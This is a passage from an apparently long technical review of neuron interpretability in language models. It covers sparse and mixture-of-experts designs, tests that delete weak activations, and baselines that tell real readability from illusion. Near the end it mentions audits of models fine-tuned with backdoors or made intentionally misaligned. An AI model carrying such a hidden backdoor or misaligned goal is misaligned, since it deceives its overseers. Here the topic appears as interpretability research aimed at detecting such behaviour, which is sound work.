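| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 86.6% |

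Guessing would give 50%. The first and last rows differ by 26 points. Width alone accounts for about 6 of those, and with 100 neurons per model, those 6 could be due to chance. The test's examples of a neuron firing were weighted toward strong activations, so the result is better evidence for the claim about strong activations than for the claim about the whole range.

The sparse model needs eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models of different widths and sparsities and fitted a formula to their losses. According to the formula, a layer cut from 64 active neurons to eight can keep the same loss if it is made about 2.3 times as wide. That would be a modest increase for a large model, but the formula comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories, which may need far fewer features than ordinary text.

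In this design, superposition is not needed in the neurons, and may never have been, but it remains in the residual stream between layers. The model has 40,960 neurons writing to a stream of 256 dimensions, or 160 neurons per dimension, a higher ratio than in Llama-3.1-8B. At most 40 neurons are active on any token. If those 40 wrote in random directions with equal strength, the noise in reading one of them would be about 0.4 times the signal.

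Korznikov and colleagues then reversed the process for one layer, training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the sparse layer's 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, while each dense neuron responded to a mixture of about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated functions, such as predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

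This shows that a wide layer with readable neurons and a narrow layer with polysemantic ones can perform nearly the same computation. It does not show that ordinary dense models are compressed in this way. The narrow layer had to copy a wider one as exactly as possible, whereas a model that learns language directly can drop fine distinctions or group related things. The narrow layer's lack of that freedom may explain why its neurons were more polysemantic than those in Cammarata's small image networks.

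### Deleting most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, mainly restricted connections rather than activity. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, tightening the limit gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations mildly, allowing one in four to be nonzero.

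A later layer needs 100 weights to read a feature spread over 100 neurons, so limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages such features. The limit also affects the residual stream. Each weight reads or writes one of the stream's numbers, and rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many. The stream therefore has a privileged basis, unlike in an ordinary transformer, and its individual numbers can have meanings. Of these designs, weight sparsity counters superposition most directly because it acts both in the neurons and between layers.

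To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues used 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with a similar loss.

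The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 parts and 9 connections. The first MLP layer produces one signal that indicates any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. If that description is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues found that the full model and dense models of similar ability all failed in this way. Correctly predicting a mistake they had not yet seen is better evidence for the description than a diagram of the circuit.

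For a model of fixed total size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, because each neuron then had fewer connections. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable. The sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones.

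The design doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons either. Some parts of the circuits had other roles in ordinary code, and some concepts were still spread over several parts, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that wider models might fix this, but that a little superposition among small groups of neurons might be inherently useful. A post about this research, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes weight sparsity as a simple way to be sure that a model has no interference weights, at a "terrible cost". That holds for direct connections between a neuron and one of the stream's numbers, but if two neurons write to the same number, a later neuron that needs only one of their outputs will receive both.

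Since nobody is likely to train a leading model this way, Gao and colleagues also tried to link sparse models to existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate activations between the two models at every layer, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers would still predict what the dense model would. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. Bridges give researchers a more readable model to study in place of the dense one, whose superposition is unchanged.

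### How much of a sparse model people can read

Small circuits can be misleading. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main result on two of three language tasks and found weaker support for it on the third. But the same search found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a sentence that opens with a man's name and "when" after one that opens with a woman's. This circuit had about 30 parts and was more than 95% accurate, while the circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten parts. Some parts also had different roles in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

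Drori attributes the problem to the search for circuits rather than to sparse training. The search is optimized to find parts it can switch off while still getting the right answer, and with enough parts available, it can assemble a mechanism that the full model doesn't use. Drori set the unused parts to zero rather than to their average values, which made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. The problem may therefore be milder in the original study, but the sixteenfold difference in circuit size is weaker evidence of readability than it first appeared.

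Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one weight at a time across ordinary text, rather than studying circuits. They removed a weight, found where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then kept the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counted as good if this undid at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, and keeping the weight only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. They tested the rules on text that hadn't been used to write them.

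| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, and it favours sparsity by a factor of about six. Even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights have no reliable rule. Many of these weights barely affect the loss, and others may have a real function that no short rule about nearby tokens can capture. Among the weights that matter most in the sparse models, about a quarter have a reliable rule.

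### Dividing neurons among experts

Mixture-of-experts models are the only design here that companies already use widely, though they adopted it to save computation. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested Elhage and colleagues' prediction that such models would have less superposition. They gave toy networks 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, with the dimensions either in one block or divided among four, ten or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension. Features in different experts cannot interfere if those experts are never active together.

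The undivided network reconstructed the features more accurately, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues call the networks with more experts more monosemantic, but they mean only that features overlap less. The networks' hidden dimensions have no nonlinearity that would single out individual neurons, so the result does not show that an expert's neurons would be readable.

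Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used sparse probes to test for 58 concepts in 12 language models. They found that single neurons in experts often identified a concept almost perfectly and did better than single neurons in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, also beat the dense OLMo-7B, so the total number of parameters does not explain the difference.

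However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so a model with many experts had more chances to do well. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They balanced the examples beforehand, but the router's selection can unbalance them again. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95. inneratom-ai's objection to other evidence from such models therefore applies here. Experts may well have cleaner neurons, but the router could account for much of their measured advantage.

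Mixing may also reappear in the choice of expert. For each expert in a model, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose it, then sorted the descriptions of all such features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single narrow subject would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 features picked at random would cover about 17 groups. Experts averaged about 11 groups in both models studied, OLMoE and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A broad subject such as medicine might span several groups, but probably not 11.

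Lasy and colleagues think that experts take on unrelated subjects because these seldom occur together and so interfere less. The same reasoning explains superposition in neurons. Training also pushes the router to use all experts equally, which scatters text on one subject across many of them. This makes experts polysemantic, but their neurons need not be, because an expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons and could use different ones for each subject.

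Herbst and colleagues concluded instead that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The two findings may be compatible, because Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert using texts in which it contributed strongly to the residual stream, while Lasy and colleagues counted every token that the router sent to it. An expert could receive many kinds of text but contribute strongly on only one of them.

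## Do weak activations carry information the network uses?

Most of a language model's neurons have small, nonzero activations on any given token. Researchers who find neurons readable have mainly described the strong activations. Those descriptions are nearly complete if the weak activations are noise, but they miss part of the network's computation if the weak activations carry features. Studying more strong activations won't show how much they miss.

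Linsefors expects weak activations to be mostly noise from the crowded residual stream. Under the two-tier hypothesis, which the "left" and "right" neuron of 2022 seemed to support, they carry features spread over many neurons. Cammarata thinks they mostly add things related to a neuron's main job. They could also form a steady background that later layers depend on but that carries no information about the text. The obvious experiment is to delete the weak activations and see what the model loses.

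### Deleting 92% of the activations

In each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the experts that the router chooses for a token contain 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations, or 7.8%, and set the rest to zero. They did not change the shared expert, a block of neurons that runs on every token. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

This is good evidence that the model does not spread its common features thinly over whole layers. In the imaginary layer of 100 neurons, an extra feature raised every neuron by 0.1. Suppose that feature occurs alone and only eight neurons are kept. Each contributes 0.1 × 0.1 to the reading, so the reading falls from 1 to 0.08 and the feature is practically lost. If the model relied on features like that for much of its ordinary work, the loss should have risen by far more than 2.9%.

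The experiment is less informative about features shared among a few neurons. For example, the three neurons that jointly picked out "social security" in a Pythia model could all be among the most strongly active on the relevant token, in which case the deletion would not affect them.

The ranking also compares each neuron's output with those of other neurons rather than with its own usual range. If one neuron varies between 4 and 6 and another between 0 and 1, the ranking may keep the first even at its lowest and drop the second even at its highest. So the result shows that small outputs are mostly dispensable, but it doesn't show that the lower part of each neuron's range is dispensable.

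### Reasoning and the nearly closed gate

The small rise in loss did not capture the damage to the model's reasoning. Tigges and colleagues restored that reasoning with what they call double-negative activations, presumably those for which the gate and the up-projection are both negative. A negative gate value becomes a slightly negative factor, so these activations are positive but usually small. For example, a gate value of −1 and an up-projection of −2 give an activation of about 0.54.

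Every positive activation of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe must be a double negative, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative.

The repair shows that the model needs something in its weak activations to reason, but not that this something is information. Double-negative activations are always positive, so they push the stream along a neuron's output vector, never against it. Suppose 1,000 neurons have output vectors of length 1 in random directions, and deleting their double-negative activations lowers each neuron's average output by 0.1. The stream would then lose a constant vector about 3.2 long on every token, about three times what one neuron adds with an activation of 1. Later layers would receive inputs shifted away from the ones they were trained on, even though the missing vector was the same for every text.

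A shift like that can matter a great deal to reasoning. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 mathematics problems and got 15.4% of the answers right. Fine-tuning between 140 and 139,750 of its weights raised accuracy to between 39% and 45.5%. The changes were concentrated on one nearly constant channel in each of the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model worked as well as an edit confined to those channels, so vectors that carry no information about the problem made a large difference to whether the model could solve it.

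Replacing each deleted activation with that neuron's average, instead of zero, would help separate the two explanations. If reasoning recovered, the model had needed only the constant part of those activations. If it recovered only when the researchers restored the actual values token by token, the weak activations must carry something specific to the text. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the choice of replacement for a removed component as consequential. Zero is a natural choice for a ReLU neuron, which often outputs zero, but a SwiGLU neuron seldom outputs exactly zero.

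### Grammar in the negative range

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence, in *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, that neurons can be useful when their gates are nearly closed. They looked at gate values before the SiLU. A typical neuron's gate values across many tokens roughly form a bell curve, but a small minority of neurons have distributions with a different shape, and much of the unusual structure lies below zero. These neurons also give very different gate values to nearly identical inputs. Kong and colleagues call them Wasserstein neurons, after the measure of distance between distributions used to find them.

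They set only the negative gate values of these neurons to zero, which made the neurons' output zero in those cases too. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. Qwen3 8B required 5%. The same change to randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

Kong and colleagues then looked for a larger group of ordinary neurons whose disruption would raise perplexity by the same amount. In Llama, they used the 40% of neurons whose gate values were distributed most like a bell curve.

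| Neurons whose negative gate values became zero | Accuracy on grammar tests | Average rise in errors on eight other tests |
|---|---|---|
| The most unusual 1% | Large drop | About 4 points |
| The most ordinary 40% | Little change | About 11 points |
| A random 1% | Little change | None worth noting |

The eight other tests covered science, common sense and reading comprehension. The order was reversed on one of them, TruthfulQA, where changing the unusual neurons raised errors by 5 points and changing the ordinary ones raised them by 2. Compared with changing the ordinary neurons, changing the unusual ones mainly made the model worse at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, rather than nouns or main verbs.

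Describing one of these neurons by its strongest positive gate values would miss a function that the model needs for grammar. But that function might still be easy to describe. For example, a neuron whose negative range distinguishes "the" from "a" would be readable in that range. Information in weak activations is therefore not necessarily superposition.

Some of the activations that Kong and colleagues removed may not have been weak. The gate factor can't go below −0.28, but at that value an up-projection of 20 produces an activation of about −5.6, which might well have ranked high enough for Tigges and colleagues to keep. Setting a gate value to zero also removes the neuron's average output along with its variation, so a constant shift could also explain part of this damage. It seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how differently these neurons respond to similar inputs.

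The negative range matters less in ordinary neurons. In Llama, it had to be removed from at least a third of them to raise perplexity as much as removing it from 1% of the unusual ones did.

### How many activations other models need

Tigges and colleagues deleted activations in only one model. inneratom-ai reversed the experiment, fixing the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons a model has to keep on each token to stay within that limit. It tested 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters.

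In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about 20 times as many on each token.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
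| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the rise may come from how inneratom-ai set the limit. Larger models have lower losses, so a limit of 2.9% allows them a smaller increase in loss. If a small model has a loss of 3 nats and a large one has a loss of 2, the limits are 0.087 and 0.058 nats. The counts are also probably higher than necessary, because the strongest activations are not always the most important. A neuron with a modest activation and a long output vector can add more to the stream than one with a large activation and a short output vector.

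Still, keeping only the strongest 8% of activations would not be nearly enough for any Gemma 3 model. Even the largest needs much weaker activations too, but researchers have checked descriptions mainly against the strongest ones. The most optimistic result about weak activations therefore comes from a design that may be especially favourable to it.

The 7.8% figure also makes the result look more favourable than it is. Tigges and colleagues had kept all of the shared expert, and when inneratom-ai counted it, the model was using about 18% of its active neurons. This fits a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 832, which is 18% of 4,608. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them, or about 550. Many of the shared expert's activations were therefore dispensable, but the model still needed more than the 320 neurons implied by the original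 figure.

Herbst and colleagues found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in dense models, which might explain why the mixture-of-experts model needs fewer of them. But the router also affects which weak activations occur, because an expert does not run on tokens that the router sends elsewhere. If it did, its neurons would probably produce many weak activations and a few strong ones with unrelated causes, but the model never computes these. This would help explain why the sorting of tokens accounted for much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in the two mixture-of-experts models where inneratom-ai compared the router with ordinary clustering. inneratom-ai has not yet run that comparison on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

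### What a small average can hide

Suppose a model has 1,000 hidden features, each active on one token in 100,000, and losing a feature costs 1 nat on the tokens where it is active. That is a serious error. If the model had given the correct token a probability of 50%, it now gives it 18%. But the rise in average loss is only

1,000 × 1/100,000 × 1 nat = 0.01 nats

For a model with a loss of 2 nats, this is a rise of 0.5%. A rise of 2.9%, or 0.058 nats, could come from losing 5,800 such features. The model would have had plenty of opportunity to learn them, since each would occur about 100,000 times in 10 billion tokens of training data. In a test on a million tokens, however, each would occur only about ten times.

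The average loss can hide even more damage if weak activations contain both features and noise. In this example, about 1% of tokens have a hidden feature. If deleting the noise improved the model by 0.01 nats on each of the other 99%, the gain averaged over all tokens would be 0.0099 nats, and the average loss would hardly change even though the model had lost 1,000 features.

The average rise of 0.058 nats could also occur without any hidden features, if predictions became slightly worse everywhere. That is roughly what you would expect if the deleted activations mostly represented related shades of meaning. The difference between these explanations matters because, in Kong and colleagues' experiment, two changes with the same effect on perplexity damaged quite different abilities.

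The most direct test is to delete the weak activations and measure the loss on rare inputs separately. If a feature appears in one of every 100,000 texts and losing it raises the overall average loss by 0.00001 nats, the average loss on the texts that contain it rises by a full nat. It is hard to know which texts to collect. Researchers could choose them without looking at neurons, by gathering passages about obscure people, text in minor languages, or code that uses little-known libraries. They could also list the tokens whose predictions worsened most after the deletion, look for common themes, and check whether those themes predict where the model fails on new text, which they should not do if they came from noise.

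testingthewaters suggests several kinds of unusual text for testing claims about neurons, including nonsense, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and rare tokens that make models behave strangely. Another suggestion is to generate a random decision problem, give the model a list of recent observations from it, and ask for the next one. The model could not have memorised the pattern, so a deletion that spared familiar knowledge might still ruin its ability to work the pattern out.

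Another way to show the damage is to convert the increase in loss into training computation, as Bushnaq proposed for sparse autoencoders. Suppose 1.7 of a model's 2 nats of loss come from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove, and each doubling of training computation cuts the remaining 0.3 nats by 10%. A rise of 0.058 nats then increases the avoidable part by 19%, which undoes about 1.7 doublings. The damaged model would perform like one trained with a little under a third of the computation.

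That sounds much worse than 2.9%, but it is still better than the 1 to 10% of computation that Bushnaq gives for a model with a single autoencoder inserted, even though the deletion affected every layer. On the same assumptions, losing the 1,000 rare features would be like losing about 20% of the training computation. A small rise in loss can therefore correspond to a large cut in training computation, but the conversion doesn't show what the model lost. The result would be the same for 1,000 missing features and for a constant shift that a few minutes of fine-tuning could correct.

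A model trained without weak activations from the start could adapt to their absence. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse transformers are close to this case, and they need wider layers to reach the same loss as models with more active neurons. The weaker activations were evidently useful at the original width, at least in small models trained on children's stories, but a model with more neurons could reach the same loss without them.

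### One direction at four sizes

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a weak activation moves the residual stream in the same direction as a strong one, but less far. This might suggest that a weak activation has the same effect, only weaker. A weak activation of a neuron for the Titanic would then always faintly suggest the Titanic, whatever text caused it.

Hewitt tested the more general assumption behind this, that the size of a vector represents how strongly a feature is present. He used gradient descent, the method that trains networks, to find a single steering vector and four sizes at which to add it to a language model's activations. At each size, the vector steered the model towards a different one of four tasks, such as writing responses with a negative tone, and not towards the other three. He also found two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task but, when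 added together, steered it towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts the assumption that adding two vectors combines their features.

A few neurons in a later layer are enough to produce behaviour like this. Let a be the distance moved along some direction, and let three later neurons contribute to an output in the combination

ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(a − 2)

A later layer could have two neurons that take as input the activation a along some direction. One outputs 1 when a is 1, and 0 when a is 4. The other computes ReLU(a − 3), which is 0 when a is 1 and 1 when a is 4. The layer would then respond to small and large activations along the same direction in unrelated ways. A small activation could have its own meaning that no example of a strong activation would reveal.

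Hewitt's result shows that ordinary language models are capable of this, but not that their neurons make use of it. He optimised his vectors to have four separate effects, and nobody has shown that training does the same with a neuron's output vector. Hewitt expects objections of this kind and replies that vectors from other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, are no more natural than his. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers autoencoders, but the objection still applies to neurons because they are parts of the network itself. He also accepts that the network may treat some directions linearly.

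Size is another reason for caution. Steering vectors have to be large enough to alter a model's behaviour by themselves, and a single weak activation usually adds much less. A small enough change to the input of a smooth function has an effect roughly proportional to the change, so a single weak activation is among the cases where the assumption of proportional effects is most likely to hold. The assumption is less likely to hold for the combined output of thousands of weak activations, since together they can move the stream as far as a steering vector does.

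In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report the closest parallel in activations that nobody had optimised. They gave Llama-3.2-3B news stories on four subjects and found units whose values fell into different ranges for different subjects. One unit usually took middling values for stories about science and technology. Stories near the top of that range also involved business, and those near the bottom had elements of sport or world news. When they tried to erase one subject, changing a unit only when its value fell within that subject's range did less harm to the other subjects than switching the unit off completely, by up to 25 percentage points across models and 14 in Llama.

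However, these units are entries in the hidden state passed between layers, not MLP neurons. The evidence that a unit uses separate codes at different activation sizes is also weak. Any direction that loosely tracks subject matter will put four subjects in some order, perhaps with technology between sport and business, so the ordering requires only one graded property. And changing a unit only within a narrower range of values alters fewer texts, so we would expect less harm to other subjects even without separate codes.

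Researchers could run Hewitt's test on neurons without optimising anything. They would add a neuron's own output vector to the stream at several sizes within its normal range, and check whether small additions have the same effects as large ones, only weaker. The J-lens that Shone and Dunlap use cannot test this, because it is linear and assigns the same words to a direction at every size. If small additions had different effects, a description based on a neuron's strong activations would be wrong about its weak ones, not just incomplete.

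## Telling a readable network from one that only looks readable

A convincing description of a neuron can still be wrong. People find patterns easily, any collection of text has patterns of its own, and even a network with random weights responds to some inputs more than others. Before trusting a set of descriptions, it helps to know what the same method would produce when there is nothing to find.

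### One unit with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the language model BERT on sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated each unit most strongly. For unit 221 of the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what songs mean. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and those from novels described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Seen alone, any one of these patterns would have looked like the unit's meaning. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

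The researchers also looked for patterns without knowing how the ten sentences had been chosen. Two people judged each set.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets judged | Both judges found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. The most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences also filled 48% of all the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers left them out.

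Shone and Dunlap list this study among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. But its units are entries in BERT's final hidden state, not MLP neurons, so there was little reason to expect them to be more meaningful than random directions. The study is therefore weak evidence that MLP neurons are unreadable. It does show that 80% of units can have a clear pattern even when the units are no better than random directions.

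Some of the patterns were real. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups, from the lowest activations of a unit to the highest, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. By chance, this would happen 1.7% of the time. Within a single collection, it happened for 23 to 30% of word-unit pairs, and most of these trends also appeared in at least one other collection. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a trend in all four collections, but if the collections were independent, chance would produce that for about one pair in 13 million.

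### Readable features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether each feature was active on highlighted tokens.

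In many settings the features of randomised models scored about as well as those of trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Features in randomised models may be easy to describe because a token normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time. Even random weights therefore process it consistently, and a feature that fires on a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as you would expect if those layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in randomised models. Descriptions of the randomised models' features were often accurate, even though the models had not learned those features.

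The same thing could happen with neurons. If we ignore the influence of neighbouring words, a neuron in the first layer of an untrained network has a fixed activation for each word in the vocabulary, set by its random weights. One word, say "door", happens to get the highest activation. If "door" appears at least 20 times in the test text, all of the neuron's top 20 examples are "door", so it looks like a door neuron. The word with the next highest activation would have nothing to do with doors, but it would not appear in the top 20.

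Shi and colleagues report that, in trained networks, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common measures.

### Comparing with an alternative

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found activity related to human emotions in a dead salmon. It argues that researchers should run their whole analysis on alternatives that lack the mechanism in question, and report how often those do equally well. If B is the number of alternatives, the estimated p-value is

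p = (1 + the number of alternatives that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 alternatives, none of which matches the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Comparing a trained network with randomly weighted copies can overturn a conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

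The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training produced the readability. Randomly rotating a trained layer's activations keeps all the information in the layer but destroys its alignment with the neurons, so comparing the layer with its rotated version tests whether neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. A network could pass either test and fail the other. Tigges and colleagues claimed that neurons are natural units, so they were right to use random directions as a baseline for the number of modes per neuron.

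Neither comparison can show that the descriptions are complete. *Dead Salmons* lists four ways an explanation can fail, and one is that the researcher measures a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Using a high share of readable neurons as evidence that nothing is hidden would be an example.

### How much counts as one thing

The percentage of neurons counted as readable depends on how broad a description may be and how many exceptions it may have. Suppose that, of a neuron's 100 strongest activations, 70 are on text about the Titanic, 20 on other ships and 10 on steam trains. The description "the Titanic" then has 30 exceptions, while the broader description "ships" has 10.

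| Description | Activations covered | Readable if 80% must fit | Readable if 95% must fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 70% | No | No |
| Ships | 90% | Yes | No |
| Steam-age transport | 100% | Yes | Yes |

Every row describes the same neuron. The broadest description covers all of the neuron's firings, but it also applies to a lot of text on which the neuron doesn't fire. If 2,000 tokens in the sample concern steam-age transport and the neuron fires strongly on 100 of them, then only 5% of the description's predicted firings are correct. A fair score has to count the false positives as well as the firings that the description covers.

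Published figures also depend on how readability is defined. In OpenAI's 2023 study, 0.3% of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored at least 0.8, but Cammarata gives 1.7% for the same study by its most generous measure. In his audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles count as readable if each may have only one main job, and about 97% if two related jobs are allowed.

Cammarata thinks little depends on details such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing, and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. That seems right about the cause of polysemanticity, but percentages from studies that settle these details differently are hardly comparable. Researchers can reduce the problem by deciding in advance what counts as one thing and applying the same rule to random directions. A lenient rule raises the scores of both neurons and random directions, so the difference between the scores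 is more informative than either alone.

### Checking the descriptions

The simplest improvement is to draw examples from a neuron's whole activation range, not only the top. In a SwiGLU neuron, separating positive from negative activations isn't enough, because an activation can be positive when the gate and the up-projection are both positive or both negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) introduces a tool that shows examples for all four combinations of signs.

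One neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B has an output vector that promotes the word "again". When the gate and the up-projection are both positive, its strongest activations have no obvious theme. When both are negative, which happens on 17% of tokens, the strongest activations mostly come where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once". These activations are small, so a list of the highest activations would leave them out and make the neuron look less readable than it is.

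Sampling a neuron's whole range of activations can reveal a second meaning, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that meaning. It can also miss meanings that are individually rare. If a neuron contributes weakly to representing 50 features, each accounts for about 2% of its weak activations, and a reader will probably mistake the mixture for noise.

Another test is to predict when a neuron stays silent. Near misses are the most useful examples for this. For a neuron that supposedly responds to the Titanic, they would include other shipwrecks, other luxury liners and other films by the same director. Near misses expose descriptions that are too broad. They are much worse at finding triggers that the description omits, because the person or model writing them starts from that description. Finding those triggers requires starting from the neuron's activations on varied text.

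testingthewaters suggests a further standard for explanations of a model's behaviour, which is that they should predict it better than simply reading the prompt. If a prompt asks for a poem in French, no knowledge of neurons is necessary to predict French output. Descriptions of neurons are worth more when they predict something that the text alone does not suggest.

A stricter test replaces a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description, as in the simulations of Tigges and colleagues, and measures how well the model still works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the residual stream. They train one language model to turn an activation vector into text and a second to rebuild the vector from that text. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original,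 the text must have carried most of the information.

But the information need not be in the text's ordinary meaning. The two models train together, and the training doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or easy to understand, so in principle the models could develop a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative about the model during training, which suggests that the models were not mainly developing a code. For single neurons, a researcher can avoid the problem by using a simulator that took no part in writing the descriptions.

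Replacing one neuron at a time has a different weakness. The other neurons keep their real activations, so a feature spread over many neurons survives almost intact. To test the completeness claim, researchers have to replace all the neurons at once.

### Removing what the descriptions leave out

A neuron's leftover is the difference between its real activation and the activation predicted from its description. If the descriptions are complete, the network should work just as well without the leftovers. We can test this by replacing every neuron's leftover with its average value and measuring the network's loss, especially on rare inputs.

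This test measures completeness better than deleting weak activations does. Tigges et al. and inneratom-ai deleted activations based on their size, but an activation's size may not show whether it fits its neuron's description.

The results could mislead in two ways. The loss may rise a little everywhere even if no feature is missing, because the leftovers include small mistakes about how strongly a neuron fires. A rise concentrated on particular subjects is better evidence of hidden features. The loss may also stay the same even though the leftovers contain a real feature, if another part of the network supplies the same information. *Dead Salmons* cites cases in which removing a part changed nothing because other routes compensated for it.

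### Planting a feature

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, but researchers can add one and see whether their method finds it.

Shone and Dunlap came closest to doing this with neurons when they audited models fine-tuned to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly audited an intentionally misaligned model. Agents given the team's text explanations did better than agents without them, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

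These are good tests of whether a method is useful for auditing, but they are easier than finding a feature in superposition. Shone and Dunlap compared each fine-tuned model with its original, whereas for a feature learned in a model's first training, there is no earlier model to compare with. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so the planted behaviours may have relied on readable neurons from the start.

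In a harder version, researchers could force the new feature to spread across neurons by penalizing strong responses from any single neuron during training. They would then confirm that later layers use the feature and give the model to someone who knows only the descriptions. This would show what the method can find. To learn about the network itself, they could leave out the penalty and observe where the feature forms during training.

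### Two networks with identical top activations

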